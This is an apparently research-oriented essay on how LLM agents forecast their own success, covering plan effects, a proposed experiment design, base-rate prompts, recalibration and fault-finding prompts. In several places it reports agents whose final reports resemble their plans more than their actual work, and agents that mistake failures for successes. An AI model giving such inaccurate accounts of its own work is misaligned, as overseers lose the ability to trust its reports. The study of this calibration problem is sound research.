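The further an agent departed from its plan, the more its final report resembled the plan rather than the work it did. Part of this link may come from how similarity was measured, since a log with few types of action will match both the plan and the report poorly. If the link is real, an agent that estimates its success afterward by rereading its plan and report may base that estimate on work it didn't do.

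### No direct test so far

As of 6 December 2026, no known study randomly varies how detailed an agent's plan is, records the agent's forecast of success and scores that forecast against the outcome. Searches of arXiv for papers from 2025 onwards found none, though one could exist elsewhere. Kaddour and colleagues recorded forecasts without varying the plan, while Liu, Oota and their colleagues varied the plan but reported no forecasts. The Minecraft experiment varied the plan and recorded confidence, but it did not separately score the forecasts made before the work began.

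### A proposed experiment

In the proposed experiment, an agent first reads the task and the relevant files. The researchers save this state and start every arm from a copy of it, so that all arms have the same observations and differ only in the added text.

| Arm | Text added before the forecast | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | None | Baseline |
| Short plan | The agent's own plan in about three steps | Whether any plan matters |
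| Elaborate plan | The agent's own plan in about fifteen steps | Whether detail matters |
| Filler | Irrelevant text as long as the elaborate plan | Whether length alone matters |
| Failure points | A plan of the same length that names ways its steps could fail | Whether naming obstacles lowers forecasts |
| Another agent's plan | An elaborate plan from a separate run of the same model, labelled as another agent's | Whether authorship matters |

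The filler arm is necessary because any added text can change what an agent does. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) compared a model's internal activity with and without a plan in its history, and concluded that separating the effect of the plan's content from that of its length would require filler and shuffled plans. In a study by Li and colleagues, general guidance that stated no priority raised by 27 percentage points the share of airline tasks on which GPT-5.4 mini looked up a given item first. The filler should not repeat the task, because repetition may help the agent. *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (2026) attributes much of the value of imagining an action's outcome to restating what the agent already knows.

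The experiment should also vary separately whether the plan is in view during the forecast and whether it is in view during the work. Suppose an elaborate plan raises the average forecast from 0.70 to 0.78 and the success rate from 0.35 to 0.39. The overconfidence gaps are then:

| | Work without the plan | Work with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast without the plan | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| Forecast with the plan | 0.43 | 0.39 |

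An agent that plans before both forecasting its success and doing the work has an overconfidence gap of 0.39, compared with 0.35 for an agent that never plans. A study that showed the plan only to the forecaster would find a gap of 0.43, doubling the apparent increase from 0.04 to 0.08. A study that showed the plan only to the worker would find that planning reduces overconfidence.

Researchers can separate planning's effect on the agent's forecasts from its effect on success without extra runs. The agent makes its forecast in a copy of the conversation that they then discard, so the forecast can't influence the work. They can then pair the forecasts from any arm with the results from any arm on the same tasks. They should word the forecast question identically in every arm.

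The tasks must require many rounds of tool use, so that an agent can't solve them in its hidden reasoning before it gives a forecast. An agent in the "no plan" arm may still plan in its hidden reasoning, so the reasoning budget for forecasts should be low and equal across arms, and researchers should record how much of it each agent uses.

### How many tasks and runs

A forecast is a number between 0 and 1, while a single run gives only a success or a failure. Measuring a change in success therefore takes far more data. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size δ, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, the required numbers are roughly

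tasks for the forecast = 7.85 × s² / δ²

runs per arm for success = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where s is the standard deviation of the change in forecast from task to task, and p is the success rate. The constant 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², which combines the 5% and 80% requirements.

With s = 0.25 and δ = 0.05, the forecast comparison needs 196 tasks. A pilot study should check the assumed value of s, since 0.15 would require 71 tasks and 0.35 would require 385. With p = 0.35, near GPT-5.2-Codex's success rate on SWE-bench Pro, the success comparison needs about 1,430 runs per arm. Running each of 200 tasks eight times would provide 1,600 per arm. Six arms would then take 9,600 runs, fewer than half as many as Liu and colleagues analysed.

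The formula for success treats all runs as independent, but eight runs of one task share its difficulty. Comparing arms on the same tasks removes that shared difficulty, but the estimate is noisier if planning helps some tasks more than others. If the tasks' chances of success have a standard deviation of 0.35 and each arm runs every task eight times, the comparison needs about 114 tasks when the effect of planning has a standard deviation of 0.10 across tasks, and about 208 when that standard deviation is 0.20. The analysis should resample whole tasks, not single runs. Hathidara notes that intervals are too narrow when an analysis counts steps from the same run as separate evidence.

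Small studies can easily mislead because of this difference in sample sizes. Suppose planning raises both forecasts and success by 5 points, so the gap between them doesn't change. A study with 200 tasks and one run per task in each arm has about an 80% chance of detecting the rise in forecasts but only an 18% chance of detecting the rise in success. If the two errors are independent, about two thirds of such studies would find a significant rise in forecasts but not in success, and many readers would conclude that planning causes overconfidence.

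To avoid this mistake, researchers should estimate the change in the gap directly and report its interval. This takes even more data, because the errors in both measurements add up. With 200 tasks and 1,430 runs per arm, the chance of detecting a 5-point change in the gap is only about 50%. Raising it to 80% takes about 400 tasks and 2,860 runs per arm, again assuming independent errors. Testing all five arms against the baseline would take about 50% more data to keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, so it would be sensible to name one main comparison in advance, such as the elaborate plan against no plan.

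### What could distort the results

Forecasts near 100%, like Gemini 3 Pro's, have almost no room to rise but much room to fall, so planning would appear harmless or even helpful. Models with lower forecasts, such as Qwen3.5-122B, are better suited to the experiment. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), that model's confidence averaged 77% halfway through web-search tasks, and it completed 31% of them. Researchers can also analyse the odds of failure, because raising a forecast from 99% to 99.5% halves the stated chance of failure but barely changes the average forecast.

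Unreadable answers could also distort the results, especially if a long plan makes the agent more likely to reply in words or break off early. If 10% of the forecasts in one arm are missing, the true average for that arm could be anywhere in a 10-point range, which is twice the effect the experiment is designed to detect. Researchers should therefore ask the agent again for a number and report the share of missing forecasts in each arm.

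An agent that has read the code may also write the patch into its elaborate plan, in which case it is reviewing a finished answer when it forecasts its success. To check for this, researchers can have a model turn each plan into a patch without further tool use, then run the hidden tests on the patches. If many pass, the tasks are too short or the plans contain too much code.

Formatting failures like DeepSeek-R1's could make planning appear to lower success. The main analysis should count these runs as failures, and a second analysis should leave them out. The main analysis should also include runs in which the agent abandons its plan. Agents may abandon plans more often on hard tasks, so dropping those runs would leave an easier set of tasks and make planning look more effective than it is.

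Choosing tasks by their results can also distort the comparison. Researchers may keep only tasks with mixed results, because tasks that an agent always solves or always fails are little help in detecting a small effect on success. If the runs used to choose the tasks also serve as the baseline, chance will affect both the choice and the baseline, as it may have done for the website tasks that had failed 25 times. The baseline therefore needs fresh runs after the researchers choose the tasks.

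## Prompts that supply base rates, and other corrections

Reference class forecasting is a way to predict a project's cost from what similar projects cost, instead of adding up the costs of its parts. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how their results varied, and uses that spread to predict the new one. Kahneman and Tversky developed the theory, and Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI turned it into a method that the UK Department for Transport issued as guidance in 2004.

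The first review to use the method was of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The project's own forecast was £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. The record of similar projects implied an even chance of staying within £357 million and an 80% chance of staying within £400 million. The line eventually cost £776 million, or £628 million in 2004 prices, so the outside view had raised the forecast, but by far too little. The reviewers had expected their figures to be too low, because the guidance assumed that a project had reached the decision to build, and the tram line was at an earlier, riskier stage.

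An agent's task usually ends in success or failure, so one number, the base rate, can summarize past results. An agent that starts a fresh session has no record of its earlier runs, so a person or a program has to put the base rate in the prompt.

### Three base-rate prompts

The prompts below use invented figures for a coding agent. Each would end with a request to estimate the chance, from 0% to 100%, that the agent will complete the task.

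| Base rate | Text of the prompt |
|---|---|
| Overall success rate | "Agents built on your model completed 35 of the last 100 coding tasks." |
| Rate for similar tasks | "This task needs changes to at least three files. Agents built on your model completed 5 of the last 25 tasks of that kind." |
| The agent's own record | "Here are the ten past tasks most like this one, with the chance of success you stated beforehand and the result. Your forecasts averaged 74%, and you completed 2 of the 10." |

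An overall success rate can correct an agent's forecasts if they are too high or too low on average, but it can't help distinguish likely successes from likely failures because it is the same for every task. A success rate for similar tasks can help with both, since it is lower for harder kinds of work. The agent's own record also shows how far its earlier forecasts were from the results.

More specific rates come from fewer tasks, which makes them less certain. The 95% margin is about 9 percentage points for 35 successes in 100, 16 points for 5 in 25, and 25 points for 2 in 10. A common compromise mixes the specific rate with the overall one:

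estimate = (successes among similar tasks + m × overall rate) / (number of similar tasks + m)

where m is the number of tasks that the overall rate counts for. With m = 20, 5 in 25 becomes 27% and 2 in 10 becomes 30%. It makes sense to do this calculation before writing the prompt instead of leaving it to the agent.

### How good a bare base rate is

Kaddour and colleagues compared six ways of getting a forecast on SWE-bench Pro. In three of them, assessors forecast before the work, after it, or after it with an instruction to look for bugs. The other three took the average, the lower or the higher of each pair of before and after forecasts. The table compares the best Brier score among the six with the scores of two forecasters that give every task the same number.

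| Model | Best of six methods | Always the model's success rate | Always 33.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.31 | 0.228 | 0.228 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.51 | 0.172 | 0.185 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.197 | 0.201 |

Predicting a model's actual success rate for every task beats every method for all three models. This comparison is a little unfair, because nobody could have known the success rate on these 100 tasks in advance. The last column shows a fairer one, which predicts 33.5% for every task. That is the midpoint of the 23% to 44% success rates that Kaddour and colleagues cite for leading models on this benchmark. This forecast requires knowing only that range, and it also beats every method.

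A constant forecast doesn't need a very accurate base rate to score better than the other methods. If the base rate is off by e, the Brier score rises by e², so an error of 10 percentage points adds only 0.01. For Claude, the constant forecast could have been off by 25 points and still matched the best method.

A forecast that gives every task the same probability can't rank one task above another, so its AUROC is 0.5. Someone who gave every task a 35% chance would turn down every contract of the kind Barkan and colleagues offered, including the 35 in 100 that would have paid. Choosing which tasks to hand over requires information about the individual tasks as well as the base rate. The agents' own forecasts contained a little information about individual tasks, with AUROCs from 0.51 to 0.68. The highest came from taking the higher of GPT's two forecasts, a method that also widened GPT's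 overconfidence gap.

### Moving forecasts to the right level

Recalibration keeps the agent's ranking of the tasks and changes the level of its numbers. The simplest version shifts every forecast by the same amount on the log-odds scale, where the odds are p / (1 − p):

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds of the success rate − log-odds of the mean forecast

GPT's forecasts after the work averaged 0.73 (odds of 2.70), while its success rate was 0.35 (odds of 0.54). The first odds are about five times the second, so the shift divides the odds of every forecast by five. A forecast of 0.90 has odds of 9, which become 1.8, or a probability of about 0.64. A forecast of 0.50 becomes 0.17. Working with odds keeps every result between 0 and 1, whereas subtracting 0.38 from each forecast would make a forecast of 0.30 negative.

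This shift moves a forecast of exactly 0.73 to 0.35, but a set of forecasts that averages 0.73 may not average 0.35 afterward. For example, if half of the forecasts are 0.56 and half are 0.90, the shift lowers their average from 0.73 to 0.42. Dividing the original odds by about 7.3 instead would bring the average down to 0.35, so in practice a program should search for the divisor that produces the target average.

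A method called Platt scaling also stretches or compresses the forecasts:

new log-odds = a × old log-odds + b

It chooses a and b to fit past outcomes. Kaddour and colleagues applied it to the forecasts GPT made after the work, and expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.42 to 0.01. The bug-finding prompt reduced it only to 0.30.

The figure of 0.01 is less impressive than it looks. GPT's forecasts had an AUROC of 0.58, barely better than guessing, so a good fit would make the parameter *a* small and pull nearly every forecast towards 35%. That lowers ECE without adding information about any task. Kaddour and colleagues also don't describe fitting the formula on one set of tasks and scoring it on another, so the error on new tasks could be larger. Still, recalibration takes little compute, and according to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), it can outperform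 training a model specifically to forecast, which takes much more.

A recalibration formula fits only the kind of forecast it came from, so it may stop working when an agent starts to plan. In the earlier example of the proposed experiment, an elaborate plan raised the average forecast from 0.70 to 0.78 and the success rate from 0.35 to 0.39. A shift that turns 0.70 into 0.35 would turn 0.78 into 0.45, leaving the agent about 6 points overconfident. If an agent begins to write plans, its users should refit the formula to forecasts made with plans in view.

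### Whether models use their record

Barkan and colleagues tested whether models learn from their own results by offering each model nine contracts in a row. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned whether it had succeeded. All of this stayed in the model's context for the next contract. In the instructions, they told models to remember past failures and explained that failing "indicates that you were overconfident".

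For most models, the tasks came from 271 that all of these models could solve and 193 that they all failed. Barkan and colleagues used all 512 possible sequences of nine solvable or unsolvable tasks, so the model would fail exactly half of the contracts at each position. They turned hidden reasoning off, as in their other single-step tests.

At the ninth contract, every model's average forecast was still above 50%. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts fell somewhat, but it accepted far fewer contracts, only about half from the fifth onwards, and its profit rose. Its AUROC did not improve, so it earned more by taking fewer risks, not by judging the tasks better. Several smaller models became worse at separating the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't.

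A forecast above 50% can be reasonable, because a model had at most eight results to go on by then. If its initial estimate was 80% and carried as much weight as eight results, four successes in eight should have lowered its forecast only to 65%. A model that declined contracts also had a record that overstated its success rate, because the record left out how those contracts would have gone. Neither explanation accounts for GPT-4.1's forecasts, which barely changed after failures.

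The models had to count their successes themselves, and a prompt that stated the rate might have worked better. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg et al., 2024), an older benchmark that tested 20 models on 30 biases, came closer to that. Its test for the illusion of control told the model that a business activity typically succeeds 50% of the time, then asked for the model's own chance of success if it were in charge. Any answer above 50% counted as bias. But some versions added that the model knew the activity well or had full freedom to run it, and experience could be a good reason to raise the estimate.

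Malberg and colleagues tested for the planning fallacy by asking models how much time a project needed, with and without telling them the percentage by which similar projects had overrun. They counted a model as biased if it barely changed its answer. The illusion of control ranked 14th of the 30 biases by average score, and the planning fallacy ranked 26th. This suggests that models responded more readily to the overruns than to a typical success rate. However, the two tests used different scoring baselines, and neither involved a task that the model then carried out.

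In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested base-rate prompts on 100 questions about world events, such as whether a company would declare bankruptcy. Four models answered each question with a plain prompt and with 37 variations. In one variation, the researchers asked, before any details, "what is the historical frequency of similar events?" and told the model to adjust from there. In another, they asked in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. The table shows changes in Brier score compared with the plain prompt, both from the main analysis, which allows for differences between questions and models, and from a simple one that doesn't.

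| Prompt | Change, main analysis | Change, simple analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency in 100 similar cases | −0.014 | −0.019* |
| Base rate first | −0.011 | −0.016* |
| Chain of thought | −0.011 | −0.016 |
| Premortem | −0.008 | −0.013 |
| Several reference classes | −0.004 | −0.009 |
| Warning about overconfidence | 0.000 | −0.004 |
| Splitting the event into parts | +0.007 | +0.002 |
| Bayesian reasoning | +0.030* | +0.025* |

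An asterisk marks changes that remained significant after correction for the number of prompts. The base-rate prompts helped slightly, by at most 0.02 on scores of about 0.22, and only in the simple analysis. In a second study with six models, combining the base-rate prompt with a chain of thought made no difference in the main analysis. Warning models about overconfidence barely helped.

These weak results are little evidence about whether supplying a base rate helps, because the models had to recall or invent one. A model can probably estimate roughly how often companies go bankrupt, but it has far less basis for estimating how often it fixes authentication bugs. The forecasts under the plain prompt also averaged 45%, so they did not show the general overestimation that agents show about their own work.

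A newer method, described in *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), gives agents a real record of past tasks. It retrieves similar tasks and shows each one to the agent as a short card with a summary, the confidence the agent stated at the time, the outcome and a lesson. The agent first names any recurring failure and then restates its confidence. The final estimate is the simple average of this restated confidence and a statistical estimate from the same record. Averaging is a sensible precaution given the contract experiment, because an agent that ignores its failures determines only half of the final estimate.

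Other information may help too. The agents in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) predicted their own scores on long, specialised tasks and were overconfident on average. Giving them more information improved both their predictions and their scores, and lowered the cost of the runs. Because the scores rose, part of the improvement in calibration could have come from better work rather than more cautious predictions.

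### Looking for faults

In psychology, "considering the opposite" means looking for reasons why a favoured answer might be wrong. Kaddour and colleagues used this technique in the bug-finding prompt. Unlike the ordinary review prompt, it told the assessor to look for edge cases, failure modes and gaps, and to report what it found before giving a number.

With the bug-finding assessor in place of the ordinary one, the overconfidence gap fell from 0.39 to 0.26 for GPT, from 0.55 to 0.40 for Gemini and from 0.34 to 0.20 for Claude. The share of failed patches that were given at least a 0.7 chance of success fell from 72% to 45%. In one case, the agent had to make a missing book identifier appear in a library catalogue. The ordinary assessor saw a plausible one-line addition and gave it an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding assessor noticed that a later function would still drop the identifier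 and gave it 25%, and the patch failed.

A prompt like this could help the assessor find real faults, or it could just lower the forecasts for all patches. To separate these effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far the forecasts fell for patches that worked and for patches that failed.

| Model | Fall on working patches | Fall on failed patches | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, bug-finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
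| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

For GPT, the bug-finding prompt lowered all forecasts by about the same amount, which recalibration can do at no extra cost. For Gemini and Claude, forecasts fell more on failed patches than on successful ones, as expected if the assessors were finding real bugs. Neither difference is significant (p = 0.18 and p = 0.09), so this evidence is only suggestive. The bug-finding assessors also cost more, at $0.52 per patch compared with $0.23.

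Having a different model judge the work did not solve the problem. In a small test on 25 tasks, GPT gave Gemini's patches an average 51% chance of success and its own 74%, but its ECE was slightly worse on Gemini's patches. Gemini rated GPT's patches even higher than its own. Agreement between models did not indicate accuracy either. Before the work began, the three models agreed in 87% of cases on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

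To correct its estimate before it has written a patch, an agent has to look for faults in its plan. The usual technique is a premortem, in which the forecaster imagines that the project has already failed and explains why. This resembles unpacking failure into a list of causes, which lowered people's estimates of success when the causes were plausible. In the forecasting study by Schoenegger and colleagues, the premortem prompt produced a small gain that was not significant. The prompt also asked for a story of success, which may have weakened its effect.

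Asking for several answers is a milder way to make a model consider the opposite. In *BAS* (2026), five models answered short factual questions and stated their confidence. All of them were clearly overconfident when they gave one answer, and asking them to consider three candidates made their confidence more reliable without much effect on accuracy. The agents in Minecraft did not benefit from an equivalent prompt that asked for several plans. This may be because only one candidate answer to a factual question can be right, so more confidence in one has to mean less in the others, whereas several plans could all succeed or all fail.

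### Training agents on their outcomes

An agent can also learn the base rate during training. Hathidara trained a small, 7-billion-parameter model on household tasks in the ALFWorld simulator. The model attempted each task six times and stated at every step its chance of eventually succeeding. Training rewarded it for success and, at each step, for a forecast with a low Brier score. Hathidara tried four versions, each with an added term that affected how widely the forecasts spread. ECE over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, and task success barely changed. A control trained only to do the task and state its confidence in the right format stayed as badly calibrated as before.

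Hathidara points out that much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. Mean confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. About 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, presumably because failed attempts last longer. A forecaster that always predicted 5.7% would have a Brier score of 0.054. The trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054, so over the whole run they did little or no better than that constant forecast.

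The agents did learn more than that about the early steps. Over the first three steps, where the success rate was 20%, their Brier scores were between 0.137 and 0.157, compared with 0.161 for a constant forecast. Their AUROC over these steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. At the first step, before any feedback from the environment, it rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

The agents learned which tasks they tended to fail, but they did not get better at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, a trained agent did improve at this in the first few steps, but the advantage disappeared over the full episode. Training therefore gave the agent something like a base rate for similar tasks, stored in the model instead of the prompt. That can be enough to decide whether to start a task, but not to judge whether a particular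 plan is good. It is also much harder to update than a base rate in a prompt.

### Wrong reference classes and old rates

The usefulness of a base rate depends on the class of tasks it comes from. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to serve models. If the two kinds of task were equally common, the combined rate would be 52%, which is 27 points too low for the monitoring tasks and 27 points too high for the coding tasks. Predicting 52% for every task would give a Brier score of 0.25, no better than always predicting 50%, while using the separate rates would give 0.18.

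Using the separate rates as forecasts would also give an AUROC of about 0.77, higher than any forecasting method reached on SWE-bench Pro, though that benchmark covered a narrower range of tasks. The forecaster would only need to know which kind of task it was. A constant forecast can't separate successes from failures because it treats all tasks as one class, but forecasts based on a few well-chosen classes can separate them quite well.

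Tasks that look alike may still belong to different classes. In *When Not to Imitate*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents instructions drawn from past successes. When a new task resembled an old one but needed a different tool, the instructions raised the agents' preference for the wrong tool by 47% compared with having no memory. Adding notes on when to use or avoid each instruction reduced the problem. The instructions described methods, not success rates, but a record of successes alone would plausibly be just as misleading in a forecast. In the login error example, a record of session timeouts that the agent fixed quickly would be of little use in forecasting its success with a damaged cookie.

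The right reference class depends on the agent as well as the task. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, success rates on AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated applications, ranged from 25% to 80% depending on the model. A published rate for "AI agents" could therefore be wrong by 50 points for a particular agent. Changing the software around a model can also change its success rate, as it did for DeepSeek on household tasks.

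Someone other than the agent should check the outcomes in the record. If an agent completes 40% of its tasks and recognises all of those successes, but also mistakes 60% of its failures for successes, its own record will show a success rate of 76%. The robot agents in *From Language to Action* (2026) kept a memory of earlier attempts, labelled by whether the agent believed it had succeeded. The memories had no consistent effect on later success, and the researchers suspected that wrong labels had made one model slightly worse at one task. Coding agents would also record false successes if their own tests passed but hidden tests failed.

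A record built from single runs is also noisy. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* found that repeated runs of the same setup often differed in whether the agent finished, and that comparing setups reliably took about five runs of each.

Outdated base rates are a growing problem because agents improve quickly. OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 23% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in March 2026, and 46% in October. Using the March figure in October would have been 23 points too pessimistic and given a Brier score of 0.30, again worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Outdated rates usually lead to underconfidence, so they could make an overconfident agent decline work it can do.

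Using only recent tasks reduces this error but leaves fewer tasks to estimate the rate from. At OpenAI's pace of about 3 points a month, a rate averaged over the previous seven months would be roughly 11 or 12 points too low. A rate from the latest month alone would be nearly up to date, but with 30 tasks a month its 95% margin of error would be about 18 points. Giving recent tasks more weight is a reasonable compromise. People may also assign harder tasks as agents improve, which could keep the success rate the same.

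### The order of the questions

If writing a plan can inflate an agent's forecast, it makes sense to ask for a forecast before the agent plans. A practical order is to supply the base rate, ask for a forecast, let the agent write its plan, and then ask again. The first question should mention that the agent will write a plan, so that both forecasts are about the same work.

A well-calibrated agent's average forecast over many tasks should be about the same before and after planning, just as it should stay about the same during the work. Suppose the average is 40% before planning and 52% after it, and the agent completes 43% of the tasks. The first forecasts were 3 points too low on average and the second 9 points too high, so planning made the forecasts worse. If the two averages were swapped, planning would have improved the forecasts. This comparison needs no control group, because it tests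 only the forecasts, not whether planning improves the work.

Until there are enough results to decide, a user could take the lower of the two forecasts. When Kaddour and colleagues did this with forecasts from before and after the work, ECE was 0.32 for GPT and 0.31 for Claude, lower than for either forecast alone. But taking the lower number always lowers the average forecast, so it would worsen the forecasts of an agent that was already well calibrated.

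The first forecast could also influence the second. Gemma was more confident when it could see its earlier answer, so an agent might stick to a number it has already given. Asking each question in a separate copy of the conversation avoids this, as long as both copies contain the base rate. Separate copies may also keep the questions from lowering task performance. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), average task success fell from 28.6% to 27.0% as agents had to report more about their uncertainty while they worked.

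Researchers have tested parts of this order, mostly in other settings.

| Step | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Base rate first | Small, inconsistent gains on world events, where models supplied the rate themselves |
| Forecast before the plan | Many forecasts before the work, generally too high, but without a stated success rate |
| Plan | Small effects on success in either direction |
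| Revised forecast | Revisions after results, partial work or a finished patch, but not after a plan alone |

*Forecast-Dojo* (2026), a training environment for forecasting agents, also tells them to start with the outside view, so that a vivid story doesn't dominate the estimate. Its questions are about world events too. In *Confidence Comes from Experience*, the agent sees its record only after reflecting on the task. Nobody appears to have compared the two orders for agents that forecast their own success, or tested whether a base rate given before a long plan still restrains a forecast made after it.
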